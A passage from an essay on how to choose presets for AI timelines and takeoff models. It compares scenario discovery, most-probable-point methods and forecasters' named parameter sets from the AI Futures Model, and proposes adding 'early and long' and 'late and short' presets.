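| Late and long | 6 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.7 |

"Early and short" and "late and long" have the same gap fraction. They describe the same future, except that the second unfolds at a third of the speed, and they correspond to the usual aggressive and conservative presets. A conventional set lacks the other two runs, "early and long" and "late and short". Their gap fractions fall slightly outside Epoch AI's range of 0.4 to 0.8 but are close to the 0.82 and 0.36 that Epoch AI calculated before rounding.

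The SSPs also come with stories that explain why particular trends belong together, and their projections include some of those links. For example, assumptions about education feed into the projections of both population and GDP, so the two can't easily contradict each other. Climate researchers also have a more systematic check called cross-impact balance analysis. Experts judge how far each state of one factor encourages or discourages each state of another, and a computer looks for internally consistent combinations. One application to the SSPs started with 13 factors, which 25 experts had helped identify, and covered about 1.5 million combinations.

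This process takes time. The framework for the SSPs came out in 2013 and the account of the five pathways in 2015, while forecasters at the AI Futures Project now revise their parameter values every few months. The SSPs, like the playground's presets, also have no probabilities attached.

### Working back from a probability

A modeller who wants a preset with a known probability can start from the result. The steps are:

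1. Give every parameter a probability distribution, including any correlations.
2. Run the model thousands of times and find, say, the 5th percentile of the date of full automation.
3. Among all the combinations of values that produce this date, find the most probable one.

Structural engineers use this method to find the likeliest mix of heavy load and weak material that would make a structure fail. For a weighted sum of independent, normally distributed inputs, the answer has a simple form. The most probable way to reach the 5th percentile is to move each input by

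z = −1.645 · w / √(sum of all squared weights)

where z is the number of standard deviations from the median and w is that input's weight. With weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the heavy input goes to its 8th percentile and the light ones only to their 32nd. This avoids the main fault of an all-aggressive preset.

The method also accounts for correlations between inputs. If the heavy input has a correlation of 0.5 with one of the light ones, the most probable combination moves that light input to its 14th percentile, while the other two stay near their 34th.

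Presets set at the 5th and 95th percentiles of a single output would have more credible values, but they would still describe a fast and a slow version of the same kind of future. To vary the shape, a modeller has to fix two outputs at once, such as an early date for 20% automation and a long takeoff, or look for different combinations of parameter values that give the same date. In the toy case with the default gap fraction, full automation arrives after 7.3 years if the requirement is 10^33 FLOP and compute grows by 1 OOM a year, and also if the requirement is 10^36.5 FLOP and compute grows by about 1.5 OOMs a year. Every automation date is the same in both runs, but the second ends with about 3,000 times as much effective compute, and so potentially with far more AI workers.

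This approach requires believable distributions, which Epoch AI has not published for GATE. Davidson's distributions are flat on each side of the central value, so there may be no single best combination. The search would also be biased toward the narrower half of each range. For software research returns, the probability density on a logarithmic scale is about three times as high between 0.8 and 1.25 as between 1.25 and 5. The choice of scale also matters, because the most probable requirement measured in FLOP may not be the most probable one measured in OOMs.

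### Searching thousands of runs

Scenario discovery looks for the futures in which a plan would fail. An analyst decides what counts as failure, then runs the model thousands of times with parameter values spread across their full ranges. An algorithm searches the results for a "box", a range for each of a few parameters, that contains many of the failures and few other runs. Uncertain Futures' overview of the method, *Scenario discovery*, lists a 2010 paper by Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert among its main resources, along with applications to water management and climate policy.

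Suppose a government plans to support displaced workers for seven years. The plan would be in trouble if AI could do 20% of tasks within three years but needed more than ten to do everything. In the toy case, about 7% of combinations meet both conditions if one spreads the requirement evenly over Epoch AI's range in OOMs and does the same for the gap fraction. Two possible boxes are:

- A gap fraction above 0.7 and a requirement between 10^35.7 and 10^40.7 FLOP. This box contains every troublesome run, but only 43% of the runs in it are troublesome.
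- A gap fraction above 0.75 and a requirement between 10^35.7 and 10^37.7 FLOP. All the runs in this box are troublesome, but it misses more than half of the total.

The analyst has to decide whether a complete box or a clean one matters more. A preset from the middle of the smaller box would have a requirement of 10^36.7 and a gap fraction of about 0.78. AI would reach 20% after two and a half years and 100% after another eight and a half, which is close to the "early and long" preset above. The 7% is a share of the combinations tried, not a probability, because nobody has claimed that all values in the ranges are equally likely.

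Thomas Kwa reached a similar result by hand in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He asked which parameter values would delay 99% automation of AI research until after 2036. The two of his eight parameters with the largest effect were how quickly software gets harder to improve and how much more efficient it has to become for AI to take over more of the work. A high value for the first delayed the median date only to 2034. The second delayed it to 2036 only if software had to become more than about 37 times as efficient to raise automation from 50% to 73%. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require high values of both.

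Scenario discovery suits planners because it connects each scenario to a decision. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, evaluated such scenarios through behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers. But a different plan would produce different scenarios, so a website could not offer one general-purpose set. Thousands of runs would also be hard to get from GATE because its solver is unreliable near the ends of several parameter ranges. An analyst could instead search the 10,000 existing runs of Davidson's model.

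An analyst with no plan to test can instead describe each run by several outputs, measure the distance between each pair, and choose a small set of runs that are all as far apart as possible. When the four runs in the first table are compared by the time to 20% and the length of takeoff on a logarithmic scale, the most distant pair is the run with a low requirement and wide gap and the run with a high requirement and narrow gap. AI arrives early and takes off gradually in the first run, but arrives late and takes off faster in the second. The pair that moves both settings the same way, from a low requirement and narrow gap to a high requirement and wide gap, is about 15% closer together.

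The runs that differ most usually lie at the edges of the parameter ranges, so they tend to be improbable. Which runs differ most also depends on the outputs measured. If an analyst measures only dates, they will be the fastest and the slowest runs.

### Presets that belong to someone

A preset can also represent one person's beliefs. To build presets this way, a modeller asks several forecasters for their parameter values before they see the results, runs the model with each person's set, and publishes the sets with names and dates. The best example is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 to replace the timelines and takeoff models behind *AI 2027*.

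AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding at a leading AI company and becomes an "Automated Coder". In the second, it catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, meaning the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the third, it improves itself without needing human researchers. Kwa counts 33 parameters in the model. On the website, users can adjust the five that matter most with the main sliders and switch off some features of the model with checkboxes.

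The website's default uses one forecaster's median values instead of an anonymous "best guess". These were originally Eli Lifland's, but the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* reported the default result as Daniel Kokotajlo's view, although the page stated whose values it used. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the team responded by making Kokotajlo's values the default. Naming the forecaster evidently doesn't prevent misreading when readers expect someone else.

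Brendan Halstead added his own set in August 2026. The table gives some of the three forecasters' published numbers. The first two rows come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the rest come from the August update.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of METR's time horizon, April | 4 months | 4.5 months | – |
| Median forecast for Automated Coder, April | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
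| Rate at which AI's research taste improves ("taste slope"), August | 3 | 2.3 | 2.69 |
| Value of a top researcher's experiments relative to a median researcher's, August | about 4 | 4 | 4.35 |

Kokotajlo's values are faster than Lifland's for both coding and research taste, so their two sets resemble an aggressive and a conservative preset. But they also disagree about how to interpret the measurements. Lifland has defended the view that an Automated Coder corresponds to a time horizon of about 130 years. Kokotajlo's median estimate was three years until April, when he lowered it to one. Their forecasts can still be only two years apart because both use a superexponential curve, on which the last few doublings take little time.

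The model is also most sensitive to that curve. One parameter determines whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier, and Kwa found that changing it alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's December values, switching to a plain exponential delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Kokotajlo doubted that he should keep his other values after such a switch, because a different curve would change what he thinks a given horizon means.

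In August the AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on this parameter by also estimating the Automated Coder's date from how much AI speeds up programmers and from the revenue of AI companies. Users can choose among the three methods on the website, and each forecaster weights them differently in an overall forecast. Choosing a method goes further than choosing an ordinary preset because it changes how the model estimates the date, although the three methods gave similar dates.

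The forecasters' adjustments to the model's results depart most clearly from a simple fast-to-slow scale. In January 2026, Lifland expected an Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model gave with his values, mainly because of unknown errors and possible data shortages. But he expected AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. His adjustments therefore shortened the time between the two milestones by about three years. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) gave dates close to Lifland's, but a little earlier for the coder and later for the expert-level AI.

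### Which values belong together

One person's parameter values may fit together somewhat better than a mechanical combination of extremes, because that person has thought about all of them. But forecasters usually estimate each median separately, and in the AI Futures Model, as in Davidson's, a run with every parameter at its median can differ from the median of the simulations.

A preset built from median parameter values can also leave out a qualitatively different outcome. In the December model with Lifland's medians, better research taste alone would not make AI progress accelerate after AI research is fully automated, because each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings would get faster instead. Adding a typical run from that 38% would let the set cover both outcomes without asking anyone else for their views.

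The AI Futures Project correlates parameters in its simulations, particularly how quickly AI's coding and research taste improve, so early automation tends to come with a fast takeoff. In 17% of all simulations with Lifland's values, each doubling from research taste alone would take less than about 70% as long as the last. That share rises to 35% among simulations in which AI surpasses the best human coders in 2027.

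Kokotajlo isn't sure that this correlation is right. He suspects that if automation comes late, companies will have accumulated so much computing power that takeoff could be extremely fast. A set containing only correlated fast and slow runs would omit this "late and short" future. Keeping a correlation makes a preset more plausible only if the correlation is real, so a good set should probably include at least one run that departs from the most doubtful correlation.

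The forecasters' values aren't independent either. Kokotajlo partly defers to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt in estimating how quickly AI's help to programmers is growing. Lifland looked at the results of a simplified version before setting his own values for the same trend. Lifland and Halstead both drew on the same unpublished evaluation for their research taste estimates. The three forecasters therefore probably disagree less than they would have if each had worked alone.

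Sharing one model narrows the spread further. With Lifland's median values at the time, the *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the December 2025 model predicted one in December 2031. The team attributes about one of those five years to new parameter estimates, another to slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and the remaining three to changes in how the model works, such as allowing for diminishing returns to software research and limits on the computing power available for experiments. Revising the equations moved Lifland's date by more than the two-year gap between him and Kokotajlo in April. A set of named presets would cover more ground if it included people who reject the equations and let them supply their own models.

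Presets named after forecasters need more upkeep than anonymous ones because forecasters change their minds. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved by more than a year between January and April 2026. Readers may also choose a forecaster by reputation and never look at the parameter values.

### The case for three simple presets

Most people can understand "faster", "central" and "slower" without instructions, but they need an explanation of the axes in a grid of outcomes, or of the plan at risk in a box from scenario discovery. Three presets are also easy to maintain when modellers revise their equations and have to rerun everything.

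They are also easier to check. The AI Futures Project's simplest model has only three parameters: how much AI speeds up programmers today, how long the extra speed takes to double, and what speed-up an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo's medians are 2x, five months and 20x. The extra speed (the speed-up minus one) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. A reader can confirm with a calculator that the Automated Coder would then arrive in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the same growth takes about 15 months, which moves the arrival to late 2027.

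Kwa makes a related argument for small models. Complicated models can be more accurate, but they are harder to understand and can be more sensitive to assumptions. He built and wrote up his version in about 15 hours, and its median date of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research broadly matched the larger model's results. A fast and a slow run of a model like this may be enough for a user who only needs a date and a rough idea of how far it might move.

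The presets in the playground and GATE are harder to defend as simple, because they change too many parameters at once to be easy to check. A preset that changes only the gap and the growth of compute is more transparent than an "aggressive" one that changes everything, even though its name takes longer to explain.

A reasonable compromise, based on the SSPs, is to keep the three familiar runs and add two more, "early and long" and "late and short". The new presets would show users that an earlier start can come with a slower takeoff, and five presets still fit on a menu. Modellers could use percentiles to choose less extreme values for the fast and slow runs, and offer forecasters' own sets on a separate list.
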